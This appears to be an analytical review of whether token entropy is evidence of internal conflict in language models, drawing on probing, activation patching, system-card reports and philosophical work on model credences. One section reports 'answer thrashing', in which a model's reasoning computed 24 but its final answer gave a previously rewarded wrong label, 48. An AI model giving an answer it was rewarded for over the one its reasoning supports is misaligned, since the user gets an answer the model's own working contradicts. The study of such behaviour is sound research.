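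The familiar meaning reduced the right answer's lead in all 11 models, by 1.3 to 2.7 nats on average. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, OLMo and Mistral with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the reduction was larger when the model more strongly preferred the familiar answer without any redefinition, as expected if the two meanings compete. The exception was antonyms, such as defining "small" as "big".

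In five of the smaller models, Wang copied activations from control prompts into the antonym prompts at three words: the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question. This restored an average of 92 to 106 percent of the lost lead. Copying all three activations from a different item did not restore the lead. It lowered the familiar answer's logit even further, but lowered the right answer's logit much more. Studying a conflict therefore requires measuring the support for each answer separately, which entropy doesn't do.

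### A measure from psychology

In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) defined conflict as "the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations". They proposed that the brain monitors conflict and increases its control over attention when conflict is high. To measure conflict, they adopted three requirements from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Conflict should increase with the number of competing representations and how active they are, and be greatest when they are equally active.

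The measure they chose is Hopfield energy, which comes from work on neural networks:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, which is negative if they inhibit each other. For two units with a weight of −1 between them, the energy is the product of their activations. The table compares this product with entropy, treating each unit's share of the total activation as its probability.

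| Activations | Shares | Entropy (nats) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 67%, 33% | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 |

If conflict is measured as the product of two responses' activations, two strongly supported responses can have 25 times as much conflict as two weakly supported ones with the same entropy. Entropy can also rank cases in the opposite order from conflict. Activations of 1 and 0.5 have slightly lower entropy than activations of 0.2 and 0.2, but their product is more than 12 times as large.

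Entropy depends only on the shares of support, not on its strength. Berlyne's own measure includes strength by multiplying entropy by the average activation, which gives 0.69 for the first row and 0.14 for the second.

Output entropy also leaves out how the system reached its final state. Botvinick and colleagues showed why this matters with an existing computer model of how people read four-letter words. When they presented a whole word, such as FISH, its unit quickly dominated. When they presented only the first two letters, the units for FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE competed before one won. The final states were similar, but energy was much higher, and stayed high for longer, when the model had to complete the word. Some runs ended in a tie between two words, but adding connections that prevented ties did not remove the energy difference.

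By this measure, a free choice can involve conflict. The researchers cite a brain-imaging study in which people moved a joystick either in random directions or always the same way. The anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to the Stroop task, was more active when the directions were random. The researchers attribute the difference to several acceptable movements becoming active together and inhibiting one another.

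Asking a language model for a random digit could produce the same kind of competition. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so with a weight of −1 on each pair, the energy would be 45 if every activation were 1, and 1.8 if every activation were 0.2. Entropy would be 2.30 nats in both cases, so it wouldn't measure the amount of conflict even under the broader definition. The narrower definition, in which the responses can't all be right, is closer to what people mean when they call a model torn.

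The measure is hard to apply to language models. The psychologists' simulations had one labelled unit for each response, with known inhibitory connections between the units. In a language model, researchers have to find the activations that support each response, show that they compete, and put them on a common scale. Logits don't provide that scale, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

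Later work also challenged part of the psychological theory. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, showed that the 2001 simulation of the Stroop task couldn't reproduce the known result that interference from a particular word depends on how often it has appeared in a mismatched colour. They built a variant to address this. Their criticism is more about how the brain responds to conflict than how to define it.

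*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looked for a similar signal in a model that processes both images and text. The researchers gave the model two Stroop items at a time and found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active on a mismatched item if the previous item had also been mismatched. Removing these features raised errors on mismatched items from 2.5 to 20.8 percent when the previous item had also been mismatched, and from 17.5 to 59.2 percent when the previous item had matched.

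Because the researchers changed the activations, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The features clearly help the model with mismatched items, but they may not represent conflict itself, since they are active in many other contexts and have no clear interpretation. Removing them had little effect on matched items, but those are easier to get right because the word matches the ink colour. After the removal, the model also sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests more general damage.

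### Disagreement between ethics probes

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether conflict inside a model goes with variable choices. They used ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios grouped by ethical theory. For each model they trained two linear probes on activations about 90 percent of the way through the network. One learned from duty-based (deontological) examples and the other from consequence-based (utilitarian) examples. They then applied both to the same scenario and combined the results into a conflict score:

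$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

Here $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the duty and consequence probes give to a positive label, and $c = 2|p - 0.5|$ is each probe's confidence. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second probability is 0.5 instead, that probe's confidence is zero, and so is the score. The score is meant to pick out confident disagreement and ignore cases in which a probe has low confidence.

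The researchers selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores. They had each model answer every selected scenario ten times at temperature 1.2, then computed the entropy of its choices between A and B. The table shows how closely choice entropy correlated with the conflict score.

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
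| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Choices tended to vary more when the probes disagreed, but the conflict score accounts for only 8 to 13 percent of the variation in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably made the relationship look stronger. If conflict scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.27 across all scenarios would appear as about 0.36 in this design. This is only a rough guide because the real scores were not normally distributed, and nearly half of Llama's were zero.

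The samples for Mistral and Llama started with 200 scenarios each, but only 62 had usable choices. The researchers reported that under 5 percent of responses were unclear, which would be fewer than 100 of each model's 2,000. Those responses could make fewer than 100 scenarios unusable, but 138 were dropped, so the 5 percent figure probably covers only the scenarios the researchers kept. Dropping more than two-thirds of the scenarios could have biased the sample.

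Xu and colleagues reported three further problems after submitting the paper:

- They had not controlled for difficulty. An ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and the choices vary without either causing the other. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both measures, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.36 between them.
- The probes were sensitive to wording. Their predictions for a scenario correlated only weakly with their predictions for a paraphrase of it, so they were probably detecting features of how the dataset's examples were written.
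- Steering along the directions the probes had found changed whether a model preferred A or B, but it did not improve the accuracy of its ethical judgements.

The steering result may reflect how the researchers trained the probes. The duty-based probe was trained on prompts about whether a scenario should occur, and the consequence-based probe on prompts about which of two scenarios is preferable. The label for the second set records whether the pleasant scenario came first, so the consequence-based probe could have learned something about the order of the scenarios. Because the two sets of prompts pose different questions, a high probability from one probe and a low probability from the other need not reflect opposing judgements about the same action.

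The probes' confidence is also doubtful. Whichever theory a scenario comes from, at least one of the two probes was not trained on examples of that kind. In a separate test, probes remained highly confident on examples from other theories even when their accuracy was close to chance. Some of the high conflict scores may therefore come from a probe making a wrong prediction with high confidence, rather than from two considerations competing inside the model.

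The correlation holds after these checks, and finding it in three models makes a chance result less likely. The score needs only one pass through the model and partly predicts how much the model's choices will vary. Comparing the score with the model's output probabilities would show whether it adds any information to them. The evidence doesn't establish that duty and consequences compete inside the model, or that such competition causes the variation.

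Xu and colleagues also stand by their descriptive finding that probes transfer unevenly between ethical theories. In Llama, a probe for duty correctly classified 67 percent of examples about virtue, while one for commonsense morality correctly classified only 51 percent of examples about justice. They take this as evidence against a single internal scale from good to bad, but differences in question wording between the datasets could also cause uneven transfer.

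### Answer thrashing

Conflict can also appear in what a model writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "internal conflict" among the traits that another Claude model scored in about 2,400 test conversations. The card defines the trait as evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Scoring text this way would miss a conflict like the one between "forest" and "hospital", where the model writes only the right answer.

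The system card also describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's written reasoning alternates between two answers. In one training episode, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the area of a triangle and repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48. Its reasoning included the sentence "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later attributed the mistake to a demon. Although its last line of working gave 24, its final answer was 48.

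The correct answer was 24, but the training data labelled it as 48, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic interprets the episode as a conflict between a memorised answer and correct reasoning, and found support for this in the activations. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, linked the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem, and its description included "the standard answer is 48".

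This is better evidence of internal conflict than the alternation alone because it identifies a source of support for 48 separate from the calculation, but it comes from a single transcript. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then answers 24.

Token entropy might not reveal such a conflict. Anthropic does not report entropy for the episode, but suppose the model gave "24" a probability of 0.99 at the end of the calculation and "48" a probability of 0.99 after "The answer is". Entropy would be about 0.06 nats at both positions, even though the two answers contradict each other. If every attempt ended with 48, choice entropy would be zero.

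Anthropic revised its explanation in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred with other text, such as variable names in code, so wrong labels were not always the cause. Memorised sequences in general seem able to produce it. Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than during Opus 4.6's training. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

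Both system cards report emotion-related activations. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. For Mythos Preview, the researchers averaged activations over 40 episodes. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The timing ties these activations to thrashing, but the model often writes angry or distressed text during an episode, and the activations may partly represent that text. The emotion-related activations are weaker evidence of competition between two answers than the "say 48" feature is.

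In interviews before Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic also asked the model about thrashing. In one reply, the model called it "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". The interviewers had shown drafts of the system card to some instances of the model, so it may have been repeating the company's explanation.

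## Contradictory prompts

An experimenter can try to create internal conflict with a prompt that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge (what it has stored in its weights) or contains examples or instructions that contradict each other. As a control, the experimenter can remove the contradiction, leave the rest of the prompt alone and measure how much entropy changes. A contradictory prompt doesn't guarantee internal conflict, because the model may ignore one side of the contradiction from the start.

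### Context against memory

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tried to detect contradictions between a passage and a model's memory while the model was answering. Their method, COIECD, computes the next-token distribution twice, with the passage and without it. It assumes that entropy stays within a narrow band in natural text. If the passage agrees with what the model has learned, adding it should change entropy by less than some amount $\beta$. The surprisal of a natural next token should also be within some amount $\epsilon$ of the entropy. Together these give a bound for each candidate token $y$:

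$$|S(y) - H_0| < \beta + \epsilon$$

Here $S(y)$ is the token's surprisal with the passage, and $H_0$ is the entropy without it. A token outside the bound counts as a sign of conflict.

However, the published procedure for applying the bound removes this comparison. It applies a softmax to the differences $S(y) - H_0$ for all tokens and flags the extreme values. $H_0$ is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels out in the softmax. With the paper's settings, the lower limit flags any token whose probability is more than a quarter of the top token's, as long as at least one token besides the top one qualifies. The upper limit flags only the least likely tokens. In practice, the test detects when another token's probability is close to the top token's with the passage present, much as high entropy would.

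The method uses the distribution without the passage only in the next step. If a flagged token has probability $p$ with the passage and $q$ without it, the method replaces $p$ with a score proportional to $p^2/q$, which favours tokens that the passage made more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a passage supports "Qatar" but the model's memory favours "Russia". Suppose, with invented probabilities, that "Russia" has 0.5 with the passage and 0.8 without it, while "Qatar" has 0.4 with it and 0.05 without it. Both are flagged, and their scores are 0.31 and 3.2, so the method chooses "Qatar". But if "Russia" has 0.9 with the passage and "Qatar" only 0.08, the method flags neither and the model answers "Russia". The method can therefore miss a contradiction when the model still strongly favours the remembered answer after reading the passage.

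COIECD improved LLaMA2-13B's answers. On Counterfacts, whose passages contain substituted answers, exact matches rose from 61.7 to 68.3 percent. On Natural Questions with the original passages, they rose from 46.5 to 47.4 percent. These figures measure answer quality, not how accurately the method detects contradictions.

Yuan and colleagues also compared entropy on 500 questions they classed as conflicting and 500 they classed as non-conflicting. Entropy varied more within responses to the conflicting questions. But they counted a question as conflicting whenever the model failed to answer it without the accompanying passage, so the group includes questions where the model had no relevant knowledge for the passage to contradict. By this definition, 77 percent of the Natural Questions items were conflicting for LLaMA2-13B and 99 percent for OPT-6.7B, a model with much less factual knowledge.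 The greater variation could come from missing knowledge or difficulty as easily as from contradiction.

A model's memory may itself contain contradictory versions of a fact, because the fact changed over time or because people dispute it. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu et al., 2024) tests whether semantic entropy is higher for such facts. It uses the number of edits on Wikidata, a public database, to identify changing facts, and reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles to identify disputed ones. The table gives mean semantic entropy for three instruction-tuned models, with and without a relevant passage.

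| Facts | Llama-2-7B, without | Llama-2-7B, with | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Qwen2-7B, without | Qwen2-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 17.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Changing | 17.4 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Disputed | 19.0 | 16.6 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

Without a passage, semantic entropy was at most 8 percent higher for changing or disputed facts than for stable ones, and it was slightly lower in two of the six comparisons. Adding a passage reduced entropy in six of nine cases and raised it in the other three. The figures with a passage appear to combine true and altered passages, so they don't show how contradiction affects entropy compared with agreement.

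The values are also unusual for ten samples per question, because entropy calculated from the share of samples in each group can't exceed 2.30 nats. Marjanović and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of the complete answers in each group and averaged the negative logarithms of these sums. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so this score tends to rise with length, and a passage could lower it just by making answers shorter. Lack of knowledge probably also contributed, since without a passage the models correctly answered only 7 to 13 percent of the questions about stable and changing facts.

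Semantic entropy didn't predict whether a passage would change Llama-2's answers either. For facts that change over time, its correlation with the size of the shift was 0.003. The number of edits to a fact correlated with the shift at −0.27, so passages tended to shift the model's answers less for facts that had changed more often.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models follow the prompt or their memory when the two conflict. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts contain false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as one sentence or as a short passage with invented details. The table shows how often each model gave the prompt's answer instead of the one in its memory.

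| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a single false sentence, which is surprising because it trains them to follow the user. But it made little difference when the same falsehood came with supporting detail. Some of the change for single sentences came from responses that gave neither answer, which rose from 0 to 48 of Gemma's 870 prompts.

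The choice depends heavily on a few attention heads. When Pandere and colleagues disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer, the base models followed the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Disabling random heads in the later layers barely changed the rate. The heads that mattered were mostly the same before and after tuning, so they conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

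These rates measure how often models follow the prompt or their memory across many facts, but they don't show how certain a model is about each one. A model that follows the prompt on a quarter of the facts could be nearly certain every time. It is therefore unclear how much a contradiction with memory raises entropy, if at all. In the experiments with false passages described earlier, uncertainty stayed low or fell even on questions the models could mostly answer unaided. A better test would compare token entropy on the same question with a passage that agrees with the model's memory and one that contradicts it, both similar in length and style.

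### Example against example

Contradictory examples allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can choose a task that the model can't do from memory. In one such task from *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), a question mark replaces the operator in arithmetic problems. For example, the prompt gives 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then asks for 6 ? 3. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the expected answer is 9. A second task uses invented words for colours and objects.

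The experiments covered two Qwen3 and two Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Changing one example to fit the wrong rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. One wrong example still lowered accuracy when the other seven were right. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the operator task, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81 percent of the time, so these errors were not random.

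Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, because each probe was trained to detect whether any example in the prompt used a given rule. A prompt with one altered example contains both rules, and a model could represent the altered example's rule without treating it as a possible basis for its answer.

The logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into next-token probabilities, gives more direct evidence of competition. For this test, the researchers asked the model to name the operator. At the latest layer they report, the altered example lowered the correct operator's probability from 0.532 to 0.393 and raised the wrong one's from zero to 0.221. If only these two operators are counted, their shares are 64 and 36 percent, and the entropy is 0.65 nats, close to the two-option maximum of 0.69. If the probabilities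 are averages over many prompts, entropy on a typical prompt could be lower.

They also measured mean token entropy while Qwen3-4B reasoned towards a numerical answer, then repeated the measurement after disabling five heads of each of two kinds. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular examples and change their output sharply when those examples change. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, shift their support towards the wrong rule.

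| Condition | Mean entropy (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All examples agree | 0.0952 | 0.0239 |
| One example contradicts the rest | 0.1161 | 0.0217 |
| Contradiction, vulnerability heads disabled | 0.1148 | 0.0167 |
| Contradiction, susceptible heads disabled | 0.1120 | 0.0205 |

The contradictory example raised mean entropy by 0.021 nats, or 22 percent. The control is good because the two prompts differ only in the altered example, but it doesn't account for differences in what the model writes. If the model spends more of its reasoning comparing the examples, the mean will cover different and perhaps longer text.

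When researchers disabled the heads and left the prompt unchanged, entropy fell. The drop must have come from disabling the heads, which suggests that they had been contributing to the entropy. Finding only that the heads were more active when entropy was high wouldn't have shown this, because they might have been responding to something else that raises entropy, such as an unfamiliar problem.

However, disabling the vulnerability heads reversed only about 6 percent of the rise in entropy, and disabling the susceptible heads reversed only about 20 percent. When Jiao and colleagues disabled random heads as a control, accuracy fell slightly, but they do not report how entropy changed. They also do not report entropy with those two sets of heads disabled when all the examples agree. If entropy fell by the same amount there, the heads would affect entropy in general, not just the rise caused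 by contradiction.

The rise is also slightly less than one standard deviation, which is too small to identify a contradiction reliably in a single prompt. If the standard deviations describe variation between prompts and the distributions are roughly normal, a contradictory prompt would have higher entropy than a consistent one in about 74 percent of random pairs. The best entropy threshold would classify 68 percent of prompts correctly if the two kinds were equally common. If only one prompt in 20 contained a contradiction, about nine in ten of the prompts that threshold flagged would be false alarms.

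Averaging entropy over the whole chain may hide a clearer signal. A rise of 0.021 nats in the mean adds up to about 10 nats over 500 tokens, which is the entropy of about 15 even choices between two tokens. Entropy at the positions where the model selects an operator might separate the prompts better than the mean does.

### Instruction against instruction

Models can often recognise contradictory instructions when asked about them. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed requests and added contradictions to them. For example, one request is for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether a request contained a contradiction, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3 percent. F1 combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. Random guessing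 scored 49.4 percent, and most open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better.

The models usually didn't mention the contradictions when the researchers simply gave them the requests. With one or two contradictions in a request, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5 percent of the time. Of the models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out contradictions most often, in 45 percent of cases. It asked for clarification in 36 percent and chose an interpretation itself in 9 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so current rates may differ.

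Despite this gap, the models may not have detected the contradictions while writing the emails, because a model may not compare its instructions unless asked about contradictions. Telling GPT-4o to check for contradictions first made it ask for clarification on 96 percent of requests with one contradiction, but also on 40 percent of requests with none. In further tests, models were more likely to follow the later of two contradictory instructions. A model that follows the last instruction could produce a confident response to a request that it would identify as contradictory if asked.

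Activations might reveal a conflict that the response doesn't mention. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for a warning before a model settles on a wrong answer. In Phi-3-mini, a measure called "trajectory tension" spiked at token 37 and the model settled on its answer at token 94, a warning of 57 tokens. Ruddell classifies Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as giving no warning.

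Trajectory tension measures how the model's activations move as it generates text, so it is different from entropy. Ruddell withholds the formula, so other researchers can't reproduce the measure from the paper. The 57-token figure comes from one response to one arithmetic problem, which is to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell counts three steps and gives 36 as the right answer. In the misleading version of the prompt, reading the problem also counts as a step, which makes four steps and an answer of 48.

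| Model | Prompt | Answer | Trajectory tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary | 36 | 1,582 |
| Phi-3-mini | Misleading | 48 | 2,806 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Misleading | 48 | 739 |

The answer 48 may not be an error, since the prompt defines a step in a way that makes it correct. The paper gives no figure for Mistral on this problem with an ordinary prompt, so it's hard to tell whether 739 is normal for that model. It also shows no individual results for Llama. Mistral's answer was fixed at token 10, too early for a 57-token warning, so the difference between the models may partly reflect how much each writes before answering.

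Even in Phi-3, the spike was an unreliable warning. It appeared under greedy decoding, but in 50 runs of the same problem at temperature 0.7, Ruddell detected a spike in only 17, although the model settled on an answer in 48. None of the 50 comparison runs for Mistral showed a spike, but they used the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one.

In a second arithmetic problem, Ruddell told the models to work out 2 + 3 × 6 in the wrong order. In Phi-3, a related measure of activation movement was 68 times as high with the wrong order as with the right one, but in base Mistral it was only 1.3 times as high. Light fine-tuning of Mistral hardly changed this ratio, and Ruddell concludes that the signal is fixed during pretraining. But Phi-3 and Mistral differ in architecture, data and training, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. One kind of fine-tuning also reduced Mistral's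 measurements from over 100 to about 2 on both versions of the problem, so fine-tuning can change the measurements themselves.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, tested a detector on many more prompts. In their data, a developer's instruction might require one format or language while the user's message asks for another. After the model finishes its response, the detector takes the final token's activations and the average activations over the response. A small trained network converts these into two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and combines them into a score called energy:

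$$E = -\ln\left(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}\right)$$

Training raises the score for responses that break the developer's rule and lowers it for responses that follow it. This score doesn't measure how strongly two responses compete, unlike the Hopfield energy in the previous section.

The detector worked well on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With a threshold that caught 95 percent of broken rules, it wrongly flagged between 3 and 35 percent of compliant responses, depending on the model. On kinds of conflict it had not been trained on, it wrongly flagged between 10 and 45 percent. The other methods nearly always wrongly flagged a much higher share.

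These results are good evidence that the activations contain information about broken rules. They are weaker evidence of internal conflict, because a model that faces contradictory instructions but obeys the developer counts as compliant. The detector also uses activations from the finished response. If the developer requires French and the model writes English, those activations will probably reflect the English text, whether or not the model was ever close to writing French.

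None of these three studies compares its signal with token entropy. Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others, including prompt classifiers, checks based on the model's output and a measure of attention, but not token entropy. It is therefore unclear whether trajectory tension or the energy score adds any information beyond the output probabilities.

A fair comparison would need to measure entropy where the instructions call for different tokens. In the email request, "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten" first conflict at the end of the fifth sentence, where the model must either stop or continue. Even if the model were equally likely to do either, the mean entropy over the whole email would barely change. If the model always stops after five sentences, entropy will be close to zero even at that point.

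## Whether entropy is evidence of an internal state

Entropy is a property of a model's output, but people who call a model unsure or torn are describing the model itself. Inferring an internal state from the output raises a philosophical question about what a model's "confidence" would be, and a statistical question about how much we can learn from an output about the process that produced it.

### What output probabilities might express

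On one view, output probabilities express how confident the model is, so entropy over its answers is its uncertainty about them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view, using next-token probabilities alone to assign a model "credences", the philosophers' term for strength of belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also treats a model's confidence as a degree of belief, which should change with the evidence. It found high confidence when the prompt contained evidence that fitted the question and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant.

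Others regard the probabilities as only statistics about text. A model could give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because that word usually comes next in its training data, without believing anything about France. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) calls people who doubt that models have mental states "deflationists". They can still use entropy to predict errors, since a statistic can be useful without expressing a belief.

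Changing the vocabulary settles only part of this dispute. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker talks about a model's "beliefs", meets objections, and offers to say "probability distribution" instead. An audience member still objects that the numbers "may not act like real probabilities", a claim that experiments can test.

A more cautious position is that output probabilities are weak evidence and need support from evidence inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. The 2025 journal version lists accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should track the truth where the model is well informed, obey the rules of logic and probability, work the same way across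 subjects, and affect what the model does.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of reading confidence from outputs. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models are generally making a literal claim about a mental state that helps cause behaviour. They consider it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but this could also happen if a model had something more like desires, whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

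Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that current methods measure them. Researchers need a rule to get from the probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "Yes", 0.15 to "Sure", 0.10 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to an irrelevant word. These probabilities are invented, but the rules and objections are from the paper.

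| Rule for the model's credence | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | Ignores other ways of saying yes |
| Total for all affirmative tokens | 0.70 | The totals for yes and no don't add up to 1 |
| Affirmative total divided by affirmative plus negative | 0.88 | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude |

A better rule would have to combine a 12 percent probability of saying "Probably" with the confidence that the word expresses, and there is no obvious way to do this. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, so any rule depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

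Entropy is less like a credence than any of the three results in the table. It is 1.30 nats for this distribution and would still be 1.30 if "Yes" and "No" swapped probabilities.

Sampling many answers avoids some of these problems, but the user's choice of temperature and sampling method then affects how much the answers vary. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and drawing from the full distribution. That removes the distortion caused by the settings, but they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reliably reflect a credence.

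Their argument works well against reading an exact credence from the output, but less well against the weaker claim that a model tends to spread its probabilities more widely when it is less confident. A measurement can be evidence of a state without equalling it, as long as the two vary together.

### From an output back to a state

The case for treating entropy as evidence, and the limits of that evidence, can be set out in three steps:

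1. A model computes its output from its activations. If the same model, at the same settings, gives different probabilities after two prompts, its activations must have differed. The output therefore carries some information about the internal state.
2. Many internal states lead to the same output, and many outputs have the same entropy. An entropy reading can't identify one state by itself.
3. The reading supports a particular state only to the extent that it is likelier when the model is in that state than when it isn't.

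Bayes' theorem turns the last step into a calculation. Writing $C$ for conflict,

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{no } C \mid \text{high})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{no } C)} \times \frac{P(\text{high} \mid C)}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{no } C)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the rate of high entropy in prompts that cause internal conflict divided by the rate in prompts that don't. Suppose 5 percent of prompts cause conflict, and high entropy appears in 60 percent of those prompts and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 prompts, 50 cause conflict and 30 of these produce high entropy, as do 190 of the other 950. Only 30 of the 220 high readings, about 14 percent, come from conflict, even though the likelihood ratio is 3.

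The next table varies the assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Prompts causing conflict | High entropy with conflict | High entropy without | Chance of conflict after a high reading | After a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The same measurement looks much better when half the prompts cause conflict. Experiments often use such balanced sets, so their results can make a signal seem more useful than it would be in ordinary use. Mason and Anand, who tested entropy on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, warn that thresholds chosen on a balanced set will not transfer directly to settings with other proportions.

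Combining signals helps if their errors differ. In the original example, another signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the chance of conflict from 14 to 32 percent if its errors were unrelated to those of entropy. The probability of the top token would add much less, because it usually falls when entropy rises. This is the practical argument for looking at activations, which may contain information that the output has lost.

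### Four tests

An experiment can strengthen the link between entropy and a proposed state in four ways:

- **Controls for confounds.** The relationship should remain when researchers compare prompts and responses of similar length, wording and difficulty, at the same temperature.
- **Information beyond simpler measures.** Entropy should improve predictions that already use response length, the probability of the top token or the topic of the prompt. An internal measure should likewise improve on entropy.
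- **Change under intervention.** If researchers alter the supposed state inside the model, entropy or behaviour should change as expected, and should change less when they make an equally large but irrelevant alteration.
- **Transfer.** The same measure should work on models and tasks that the researchers did not use to develop it.

Few of the studies described so far do well on more than one or two of these. The difficulty probe transferred poorly to new problems, the ethics probes lacked a control for difficulty, and disabling attention heads reversed only a small part of the rise in entropy on contradictory prompts.

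### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough attempt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They studied whether a model's confidence influences its decision to leave a question unanswered. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, which is closely related to entropy but not the same. They converted 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice with four options and recorded each model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

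GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, more often on those where it had been less confident. A 0.1 increase in confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the abstention rate. Since the confidence figures came from a run with no option to abstain, the decision to abstain can't have affected them.

The study also controlled for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs with the options reordered. Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did, and adding difficulty to confidence improved the prediction only a little. But confidence alone scored only 0.106, and difficulty 0.019, on a measure of fit that runs from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction), so GPT-4o's decisions must also have depended heavily on other factors.

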